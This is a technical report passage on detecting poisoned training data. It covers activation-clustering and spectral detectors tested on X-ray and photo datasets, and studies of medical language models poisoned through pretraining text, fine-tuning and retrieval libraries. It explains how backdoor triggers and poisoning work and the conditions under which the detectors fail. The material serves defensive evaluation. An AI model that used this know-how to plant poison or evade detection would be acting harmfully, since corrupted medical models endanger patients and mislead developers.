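Both detectors use activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for each image, because poisoned images are hard to separate by their pixels. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with nearly 100% accuracy using activations, but only 59% using pixels. A network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, so the activations of poisoned images differ from those of clean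 ones.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed scoring each image by how far it lies from the rest of its class in one particular direction. Let aᵢ be the list of activations for image i. For each class, the method has three steps:

1. Calculate the class average, ā, and subtract it from each image's activations.
2. Find the direction v in which the activations vary most. Mathematically, this is the leading right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are aᵢ − ā.
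3. Measure how far each image lies from the average in that direction, and square the result.

The score is therefore

sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

Suppose a class has 90 clean images at position 0 along this direction and ten poisoned images at position 10. The class average is 1, so each clean image scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and each poisoned image scores (10 − 1)² = 81.

Tran and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images and retrained the network. In one of their harder cases, 57 of 250 poisoned photographs remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on unpoisoned data made the same error 1.2% of the time.

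Their method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it would discard 3,750 images. If no more than 250 images were poisoned, at least 3,500 of those discarded would be clean.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, still uses the technique to pick out suspicious images before further processing. Tamang used the scores to rank images and did not remove any. Raw scores are not comparable between classes, so Tamang gave each image a percentile rank ŝᵢ, from 0 to 1, within its class.

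### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a network can give two images the same answer for different reasons. It classifies a clean X-ray as "normal" because of how the lungs look, and a poisoned one because of the bright square. The activations from the two kinds of image should therefore form separate groups.

Tamang's version reduces each image's activations to ten numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible. It then divides each class in two with k-means. This method places two centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its images. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

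K-means always produces two clusters, even in a class with no poisoned images, so the detector needs a rule for deciding when a split is suspicious. Chen and colleagues noticed that sound classes tended to divide into roughly equal halves. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster usually contained nearly all the poisoned images and little else. Tamang therefore flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of the class:

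fᵢ = 1 if image i is in the smaller cluster and that cluster holds at most 35% of the class

fᵢ = 0 otherwise

The combined score gives equal weight to the two detectors:

gᵢ = ½ŝᵢ + ½fᵢ

An image that the clustering detector flags always scores at least 0.5, and any other image scores at most 0.5, so the spectral rank only affects the order of images within each group. The software also applies a stricter "both agree" rule, which selects an image only if the clustering detector flags it and its spectral rank is at least 0.9.

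### Four ways to score a detector

Here a "positive" is an image that the detector flags as poisoned, whatever its diagnosis. The scoring program counts true positives (TP, poisoned images flagged), false positives (FP, sound images flagged), false negatives (FN, poisoned images missed) and true negatives (TN, sound images left alone). Three measures follow from these counts:

- The true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags.
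- The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of sound images that it flags.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned.

AUROC applies to scores rather than flags. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

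One PneumoniaMNIST run had 235 poisoned images, about 5% of the training set:

| Rule | TP | FP | FN | TN | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering flag | 235 | 0 | 0 | 4,473 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both agree | 145 | 0 | 90 | 4,473 | 61.7% | 0% | 100% |

The stricter rule missed 90 poisoned images and had no offsetting benefit. After poisoning, 1,449 images had the label "normal", and only a tenth of them, about 145, could have a rank of at least 0.9, so the rule could not have found all 235 poisoned images.

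AUROC alone can mislead. In the same run, the spectral ranking had an AUROC of 0.941, which the software's automatic report labelled "excellent", but only 73 (31.1%) of the 235 highest-ranked images were poisoned. A reviewer who examined only those images would have missed the other 162 poisoned images.

### Results on X-rays and photographs

The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Spectral AUROC | Clustering true-positive rate | Combined AUROC |
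|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 75.6% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 76.8% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 76.2% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
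| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 76.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

The attack worked at every rate, so the detectors always had a working attack to detect. Networks trained on clean data made the attacker's intended error on only 3–4% of images with the trigger, so ordinary mistakes explain very little of the attack's success.

The fall in clean accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST at 10% is mostly due to one run. Accuracy in the five runs was 80.8%, 46.8%, 83.2%, 85.7% and 81.7%. The worst network did less well than always answering "pneumonia" would have, and Tamang could not establish why. The other four averaged 82.8%, about 4 percentage points below the control, so the attack may still have lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

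On the X-rays, the combined score beat the spectral score at every poisoning rate. Tamang did not establish whether it also beat clustering alone, because the table gives clustering's true-positive rate instead of its AUROC. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC equals (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2. At 10% poisoning on PneumoniaMNIST, clustering found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run and raised no false alarms, so its average AUROC was about 0.998. The combined score's AUROC was 0.996, a tiny difference that gives no reason to prefer the combination in that case.

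### Why clustering failed at 10% on CIFAR-10

At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the clustering detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, probably because the poison made up too much of the target class for the 35% rule to work.

Let p be the poisoning rate and q the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. All the poisoned images come from other classes, so relabelling them increases the target class's share to q + p. The poisoned share of the target class is therefore

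p / (q + p)

At 10% poisoning, this gives about 28% for PneumoniaMNIST (0.10 / (0.258 + 0.10)) and 50% for CIFAR-10 (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10)). The saved counts from the runs match both figures. If the smaller cluster contains the poisoned images and little else, it stays under the limit for the X-rays and exceeds it for the photographs.

Setting the formula equal to 0.35 gives the poisoning rate at which this should start to happen:

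p = (0.35 / 0.65) × q ≈ 0.54q

The limit would be near 14% for PneumoniaMNIST and 5.4% for CIFAR-10. In the 5% runs on CIFAR-10, poisoned images already made up a third of the target class, and fewer than 200 more would have taken them past the limit. These limits are untested inferences, and they assume that the clusters closely match poisoning status. The X-ray results support that assumption, because the flagged images were almost exactly the poisoned ones. For CIFAR-10 at 10%, Tamang did not inspect the clusters that the rule suppressed.

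Adding more poison could make the detector stop working here, although filters usually work better when a larger share of the data is poisoned. The problem is worse when the target class is small. If 200 of 10,000 X-rays have the label for a rare disease, an attacker who falsely gives that label to 108 others would exceed the limit with a poisoning rate of only 1.1%. The hypothetical test specified earlier is much safer in this respect, because even 500 poisoned images would make up only 5.9% of the 8,500 X-rays labelled "normal".

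Raising the limit would not solve the problem. The smaller of two clusters cannot hold more than half the class, so a limit of 50% would flag a cluster in every class, poisoned or not.

Chen and colleagues preferred a different check, which they called exclusionary reclassification. The tester removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network without it, and asks that network to classify the removed images. The cluster is probably sound if most images receive their recorded labels, and probably poisoned if most receive a different label. This check takes more computing time but does not rely on the cluster's size. It worked in all their experiments, although no class was more than about a third poisoned.

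### Why the spectral score fell

The spectral score does not use the 35% rule, so the rule cannot explain why that score fell to 0.545. Tamang did not explain this failure, but the formulas suggest two causes.

Using percentile ranks within each class limits the AUROC. Every class has a top 10%, even one with no poisoned images, so some sound images always rank high. In PneumoniaMNIST at 5% poisoning, spectral scores that separated the poisoned images perfectly would put them in the top 16% of ranks in the "normal" class. But sound pneumonia images would still have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some would outrank poisoned images. The best possible AUROC would be about 0.941, and the measured value was 0.940.

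The same calculation for each rate gives:

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Best possible spectral AUROC | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.851 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.778 | 0.545 |

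On the X-rays, the detector did almost as well as percentile ranks allowed at every rate, so its apparent decline came mostly from how the software converted the scores. Converting them to percentile ranks also weakens the comparison between the combined and spectral scores, because it discards information about which class is suspicious, while the clustering flag provides that information.

Ranks do not explain the whole fall on CIFAR-10 at 10%, where the best possible score was still 0.778. The other likely cause is that the class average moves towards the poisoned images as their number grows. In the earlier example, ten poisoned images at position 10 scored 81 and the 90 sound ones at position 0 scored 1. If the class had 50 of each, the average would be 5 and every image would score 25, even though the two groups would still be far apart.

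This account fits the result, since poisoned images made up exactly half of the target class. It also agrees with the original theory, in which Tran and colleagues prove that the method works under certain conditions only when poisoned images make up less than half of a class. It is still an inference, because real activations are spread out and the leading direction may not run straight between the two groups.

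Tran and colleagues also used far less poison than the percentages suggest. They added at most 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. Tamang's 10% was a share of the whole dataset and came to 5,000 images. Comparing only the percentages would make it look as if the same method had succeeded in one study and failed in the other at the same poisoning rate.

### False alarms on sound data

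In the control runs, clustering raised no false alarms on PneumoniaMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it raised none in three runs, but it flagged 1,731 clean photographs (3.5% of the dataset) in another run and 1,499 (3.0%) in another. The only intended difference between the runs was the seed.

Tamang suggests that some networks may have learned natural subgroups within a class, which k-means then separated. The counts fit this idea. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 photographs, so 1,731 and 1,499 photographs are 34.6% and 30.0% of a class. In each run, the smaller cluster from a single class may have fallen under the 35% limit. If so, about 20 more photographs in the smaller cluster would have prevented the first false alarm.

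Unpoisoned classes sometimes split unevenly. Chen and colleagues found that two of the ten they examined divided 70 to 30, so a 35% limit would have flagged both. Exclusionary reclassification correctly identified both as unpoisoned. Similar splits are plausible in medicine, where a "pneumonia" class might contain both children and adults, or both portable and fixed-scanner images. A hospital that discarded the smaller cluster could lose most of its images of one group of patients.

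### Rare poison and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 3% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how much of the data is poisoned. If r is the poisoning rate, precision is

precision = (r × true-positive rate) / (r × true-positive rate + (1 − r) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 99% of poisoned images and 3% of sound ones in an archive of a million X-rays:

| | 250 poisoned images (0.025%) | 50,000 poisoned images (5%) |
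|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged | About 248 | 49,500 |
| Sound images flagged | About 29,993 | 28,500 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 63% |

With 250 poisoned images, a reviewer would examine about 122 flagged images for each poisoned one. For half the flagged images to be poisoned, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.025%. A test at 5% poisoning can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be against a small attack, even if its true- and false-positive rates are the same in both cases.

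Published results can have the same problem. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a filter against 16 sets of 50 poisoned photographs. It removed 799 of the 800, and only 0.6% of the clean images. If each test used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the filter would have removed about 300 clean images and 50 poisoned ones per test, so only about one in seven of the removed images would have been poisoned.

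### What zero false alarms can establish

Clustering flagged none of the 4,708 sound X-rays in the PneumoniaMNIST control. This does not mean that its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were f and each image were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be (1 − f)⁴⁷⁰⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

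f = 1 − 0.05^(1/4,708) ≈ 0.00064

That is about 640 false alarms per million images. In the archive with 250 poisoned images, precision could therefore be as low as 28% even if the detector still found 99% of those images.

The five control runs do not amount to 23,540 separate images, because each run used the same 4,708. Even the figure of 640 may be too optimistic. The detector flags whole clusters, so its false alarms come in large groups, as they did on CIFAR-10. This makes the number of runs more important than the number of images. If five independent runs produce no false alarms, the chance that the next run will produce any could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, where two of the five runs had false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is roughly 5% to 85%.

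More control runs would narrow these ranges, and each run takes little compute on images this small. A hospital with a large model may have enough compute for only a few runs, and should then report the range along with the observed rate.

### What a test report should include

The software in this study writes a short report after each run. For the run with 235 poisoned X-rays, the report's headline is that the combined score caught all of them when it flagged exactly 235 images. A hospital could not reproduce that result because it would not know how many images were poisoned. A headline based on the clustering rule, which does not need that number, would have been just as good and less misleading.

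A reader needs the following information to judge a test:

- The dataset, the size of the images, the number in each class, the model and the exact version of the software.
- The threat model, trigger and target class, with the number of poisoned images, the poisoning rate and the poisoned share of the target class.
- The attack success rate and clean accuracy before any defence, beside the same figures for a model trained on unpoisoned data.
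- Each detection threshold, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results.
- The counts of true and false positives and negatives for every run. An average of 0% and 3.5% would conceal the fact that some runs raised no false alarms and others raised more than a thousand.
- False alarms on unpoisoned data, with a confidence interval and a list of the patient groups or diagnoses affected.
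- Undefined results, marked as undefined. If a detector flags nothing, its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is neither a perfect score nor a zero.
- The precision to expect at the poisoning rate in the threat model, if the test used a higher one.
- For a filter, the attack success rate and clean accuracy after removing the flagged images and retraining. Tamang measured detection only, so the study cannot establish how much a hospital would gain by using the detectors.
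- The attacks that the tester did not try, which here include every kind except a visible patch with a false label.

Official documents recommend or require some of this, but leave most of the test design to the tester. Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy is voluntary and makes no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document security and resilience, but doesn't prescribe this kind of test. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but sets no minimum detection rate. Manufacturers need to check how and when it applies to their own devices. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, named data poisoning as a risk in draft guidance from January 2025. The draft recommends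 that manufacturers explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model, with at least penetration tests and tests using malformed inputs. Neither is designed to find poisoned training images, so a manufacturer worried about them would need to add a test like the one described here. For clinical performance studies, the draft also recommends setting success criteria in advance, hiding test data from developers and reporting results for patient subgroups, which would also be sensible in a poisoning test. The guidance was not yet in force in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Manufacturers may face questions before then. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a sharp rise in the agency's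 security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning, and notes that some concern products that never connect to the internet.

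## Testing with false medical text

Every X-ray in the earlier tests came with a label, so a tester could describe the poison as a bright square in the image and a wrong diagnosis in the label. Language models learn from sentences, which have no separate label. A false sentence about a medicine can be fluent and look just like thousands of true ones, so a reviewer needs medical knowledge to recognise it.

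### Deciding whether a passage is false

A passage can mislead even when its numbers are right. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A medical leaflet could likewise give the correct number of people who reported any symptom after a vaccination but describe them all as injured by the vaccine.

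The researchers trained a language model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, and then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Some of these answers repeated the story without the number, so a search for the number alone would have missed them. Labelling and scoring each claim separately is safer.

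The label also needs a date, because accepted advice changes. Until about 1990, many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Doctors now recommend the back, because sleeping on the front raises the risk of sudden infant death. A 1970 leaflet with the old advice is genuine and well meant, but a model that repeats that advice today could cause a death. If someone changes the leaflet's date to this year, it becomes a forgery even though the medical text is the same. For each sample, the tester should record which guidance the reviewers used and when it was in force.

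### Replacing part of The Pile

The best-known test with false medical text is by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, these 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. Alber and colleagues poisoned some topics and kept others as controls.

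They also considered which parts of The Pile an attacker could reach. They classed a part as "stable" if experts, peer reviewers or similar moderators controlled its content, and as "vulnerable" if anyone could add to it. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that about 27.4% of the medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources. Some of these classifications are debatable. Wikipedia, for example, counts as stable because its editors usually remove vandalism, but the researchers acknowledge that a well-timed edit could still end up in a training set.

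The main experiment used seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was an unpoisoned control. For each of the other six, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of all the training tokens with false articles about one of the three fields. These runs are best seen as stress tests, because those rates are high for topics that appear in so few documents, and the false articles may have made up much of the training text on them.

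The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate, using false text about vaccines. They also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on 104.7 billion tokens. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the false text amounted to about a million tokens in 2,000 articles.

The researchers tested the models by giving them the start of a sentence, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment", and letting them continue. Human reviewers then read hundreds of passages from the poisoned and unpoisoned models and judged whether each one was harmful.

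| Share of training tokens replaced | Subject of the false text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | One of the three medical fields | More harmful text on the poisoned topics, and also on other medical topics |
| 0.01% | Vaccines | Wrong information in more than 10% of answers |
| 0.001% | Vaccines | Harmful content in more than 7% of answers |

The result for 0.01% comes from Ars Technica's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025), and the others come from TechSpot. The percentages would be easier to interpret if compared with the unpoisoned model's rate, since that model makes mistakes too. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as finding "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at the lowest poisoning rate. The physician Babatunde Carew gives a P value of 0.038 for this result,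 so chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 4% of the time.

The 4.8% in the quotation is almost certainly a rise in percentage points, although the wording could also mean a relative increase. A relative increase of 4.8% in a rate of about 7% would be only a third of a percentage point. Reviewers would have had to read tens of thousands of passages from each model to distinguish that from chance, but they read only hundreds.

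A rise of 4.8 percentage points is still small for a test that relies on human judgement, amounting to fewer than ten passages in a sample of 200. Reviewers who know which model wrote a passage may be quicker to call it harmful, so testers should hide this from them. Testers should also specify what medical training reviewers need and have at least two people judge each passage. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study is a good example, as two annotators labelled 240 answers without knowing how the model had been trained, and agreed on every label for arson arrests.

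Because the harm spread to other medical topics, a tester who compared poisoned with unpoisoned topics in the same model would underestimate the damage. The control needs to be a separate model trained on sound text.

### Why medical exam questions missed the damage

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as the unpoisoned one on standard benchmarks. They used two tests of general language ability and five of medical knowledge:

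| Medical benchmark | Questions | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | Medical licensing exams |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Research abstracts |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 272 | General test of knowledge |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 265 | General test of knowledge |

The format of these tests probably explains much of the result. They cover all of medicine, so few questions concern any one attacked topic. If 20 of the 1,273 MedQA questions were about vaccines and the poison caused five more wrong answers, the score would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. In most of the tests, the model also chooses between fixed answers, whereas the reviewers judged text that it wrote. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with each question, and a model can find the right answer there even if it learned something false in training. Finally,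 models this small may do little better than guessing on many exam questions, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap outside medicine. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared them with models trained on true statements in the same format. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. The researchers then used a fixed rule to pick a capital from eight cards based on the models' yes-or-no answers. Training on false statements raised the share of picks that were the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

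Direct questions can also miss damage. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that changed from the true capital to the false one. A hospital that plans to use a model to draft discharge letters should therefore test it on discharge letters, because neither exam questions nor direct questions about the attacked facts reliably predict what it will write.

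The same study shows why a benchmark score needs a matched control. Training one model on false capitals lowered its accuracy on 14,042 general questions by 4.39 percentage points. Training it on true capitals instead lowered accuracy almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the false statements.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

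Since the benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, Alber and colleagues built a check for individual answers. It compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts in which each entry links two concepts by a relationship, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". They used a graph called BIOS, which other researchers had compiled automatically from the medical literature, and cut it down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The check works as follows:

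1. A language model, GPT-4, reads the answer and rewrites each medical claim as a concept, a relationship and another concept.
2. A smaller model finds the closest concepts and relationships in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program ignores looser ones.
3. The program looks for the resulting fact in the graph. If the fact is there, the claim passes. Otherwise, the program treats it as false.
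4. If the original claim contains a negative, the program reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" first becomes "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke". That is not in the graph, so the original claim passes.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.7%. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly.

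Those figures are enough to work out how often it flagged harmless passages. Let h be the share of passages that were harmful. The check missed 8.1% of these, and its false alarms came to 0.919h × (1/0.803 − 1), or about 0.225h. Together, the two kinds of error made up the remaining 21.9% of passages:

0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219

This gives h ≈ 0.715. For every 1,000 passages, the results would have been roughly:

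| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (715) | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless (285) | 161 | 124 |

The check therefore flagged about 56% of harmless passages. Its F1 score of 85.7% obscures this because most passages in the test were harmful. Even a program that flagged every passage would have scored 83.4%.

Harmful passages would be much rarer in normal use. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the check would flag about 64 of the harmful answers and 525 of the harmless ones. Only 11% of its warnings would be correct, and doctors would probably soon ignore them.

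Some of the false alarms come from gaps in the graph, because the check treats any fact it cannot find as false. When the researchers replaced BIOS with UMLS, a large medical thesaurus, the check caught 94.5% of harmful passages, but by the same calculation it flagged about 92% of the harmless ones. UMLS contains few relationships other than synonyms, and has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Errors in extracting the claims may also cause false alarms. With manual extraction, the false-alarm rate works out at about 22%, but that test used a different set of passages, half of them harmful.

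A graph also goes out of date. Checking text against it will flag a new treatment as false until someone adds it to the graph, and will let withdrawn advice pass until someone removes it. BIOS drew on research papers, and old papers contain plenty of advice that doctors have since abandoned.

Even a perfect version of this check would leave the model poisoned, because it screens the model's output and does not identify the training documents that caused the error. A developer who wanted to remove those documents would still need a filter for training data or good provenance records.

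Alber and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models by telling them to follow the best evidence, by giving them research abstracts to consult, and by training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced harmful output. The evidence against the first two is weaker than it seems, because they were tested on the model with 0.001% poison. The harm from that poison was only just statistically significant, so a test of similar size would probably not have detected a method that removed half of it. The models also had no training in following instructions, so commercial chatbots might respond better.

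### Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested poisoning during fine-tuning, using 1,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-III for training and 200 for testing.

The researchers chose three tasks: deciding whether a patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribing medicines, and ordering diagnostic tests. The poisoned answers advised against the vaccine, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, or ordered unnecessary scans. They fine-tuned commercial models from OpenAI, several versions of the openly available Llama, and PMC-Llama, a medical model. The table shows how often three of the models gave each recommendation after training on clean or poisoned answers.

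| Model | Vaccine: clean | Vaccine: poisoned | Dangerous drugs: clean | Dangerous drugs: poisoned | Ultrasound: clean | Ultrasound: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100.0% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% | 23.9% | 84.6% |

The clean-trained models are the right comparison, because fine-tuning changed behaviour even without poison. Before fine-tuning, PMC-Llama recommended the vaccine to only 36% of patients. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would have shown a fall of about 34 percentage points, instead of the 86-point fall from the clean-trained model.

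Yang and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0% to 100%. Harmful recommendations became more common as the share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off at about 75%. The attack needed a substantial share of the data, whereas backdoors in other language models needed only a roughly fixed number of documents. This is probably because the poisoned answers had no trigger, so clean answers contradicted them, as happens with flipped labels.

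The researchers then gave medical exam questions to versions of GPT-4o trained entirely on clean or entirely on poisoned answers:

| Task in fine-tuning | MedQA: clean | MedQA: poisoned | MedMCQA: clean | MedMCQA: poisoned | PubMedQA: clean | PubMedQA: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.9% | 78.9% | 73.6% | 69.9% | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% | 80.2% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 67.7% | 61.2% |
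| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% | 81.5% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 61.6% | 64.3% |

They describe performance as similar, which is fair for most of the comparisons. But the drops on MedMCQA after the vaccine attack and on PubMedQA after the drug attack are both more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance differences between sets of questions. This would rarely help a hospital detect an attack, because it would see a score of 69.9% and have no clean version of the model to compare it with.

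Poisoning may be detectable in a model's parameters. Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest values in the adapter tended to be higher when more of the training data was poisoned. Yang and colleagues compared adapters trained on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned data but set no threshold for flagging one, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They note that a defender would also need an unpoisoned adapter for comparison. Shrinking the larger values reduced the attack's success on X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on other tasks.

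Another defence was to reword the question and check whether the answer changed. Rewording lowered the attack success rate by an average of 43% for poisoned GPT-4o and 17% for poisoned Llama-3.3. The researchers then tried an adaptive attack by including reworded questions in the poisoned training data. Against this attack, rewording lowered the success rate by an average of only 10% for GPT-4o and raised it by an average of 1% for Llama-3.3, so a tester who left out the adaptive attack would have greatly overrated the defence.

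### Poisoned documents that a model looks up

Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a library of documents before answering and give the model what they find. An attacker who puts a false document in the library can change the system's answers without changing the training data. The attack is prompt injection if the document contains hidden commands. If it contains only false medical information, researchers usually call the attack retrieval poisoning or knowledge poisoning.

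A May 2026 study by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of adding 40 poisoned entries to libraries of medical images paired with text. The poisoned entries always made up less than 1% of the library. Five models answered questions, wrote reports and classified images, and their performance fell by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean library.

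The average combines cases where the system found a poisoned entry with cases where it did not. GPT-5's results on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC show the difference between the two kinds of case. The results are on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No library | 61.3 |
| Clean library | 73.2 |
| Poisoned library, with one of two search methods | 63.5 or 66.7 |
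| Only the questions for which the system found a poisoned entry | 50.0 |

When the system retrieved a poisoned entry, GPT-5 did worse than with no library. The comparison is inexact because the last row covers only some of the questions, which may have been harder than the rest. Still, a tester should report how often the system retrieves poisoned entries separately from what happens when it does. The researchers also tried filters that removed unusual images, unusual text, and entries whose image and text did not match. None of them much changed how often the system retrieved poisoned entries.

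Retrieval poisoning is easier to investigate than poisoned training data because the system can log which documents it used for each answer, and a tester can remove a suspect document and ask the question again without retraining the model. But fixing one does not fix the other. When Alber and colleagues gave their poisoned model genuine research abstracts to read, its harmful output did not fall significantly.

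Models are also poor at spotting bad documents on their own. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) tested models on clinical guidelines with warnings or allergy information removed, or with doses changed. The models selected the harmful version in 56% of 5,332 evaluations. GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of outdated versions but did no better than other models when the change affected the meaning. Testing only with outdated guidelines would therefore have made the model look far safer than it was.

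### Which labelling criteria work for text

Intent changes least of the four criteria for judging data. But it may be harder to establish in web text than in a hospital archive, because people who spread false claims about vaccines often believe them.

Origin is less useful for text than for scans because a hospital may know who edited an X-ray, but web pages rarely come with a record of who edited them. Sorting sources into "stable" and "vulnerable" is a rough substitute, and it does not identify outdated advice. Alber and colleagues class a collection of books published before 1919 as stable because nobody can now corrupt them, although their medical advice is more than a century old.

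The effect criterion still works, but the tester has to measure harm in the text a model writes, not only its accuracy on exam questions. The best control is a model trained on corrected versions of the same passages, as in the bushfire study. This separates the effect of the false claims from the effect of training on more text about the subject.

Judging content is the step that changes most when the data is text instead of images. A radiologist can compare a label with an image, but a reviewer has to compare a sentence with medical knowledge at a particular date. Label flipping and clean-label poisoning therefore have no exact equivalent in ordinary prose. The closest thing to a clean-label sample may be an article in which every sentence is true but a warning is missing.

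The three labels proposed earlier can still describe these cases:

| Passage | Harmful | Tampered with | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1970 leaflet on babies' sleep, with its correct date | Yes, if the model repeats it as current advice | No | No |
| The same leaflet with this year's date | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Unknown without evidence of purpose |
| A sincere post that exaggerates a vaccine's risks | Yes, if the model repeats the claim | No | No |
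| A guideline from which someone has removed a warning | Unknown until tested | Yes | Unknown without evidence of purpose |
| An invented research article planted by a tester | Unknown until tested | Yes | Yes |

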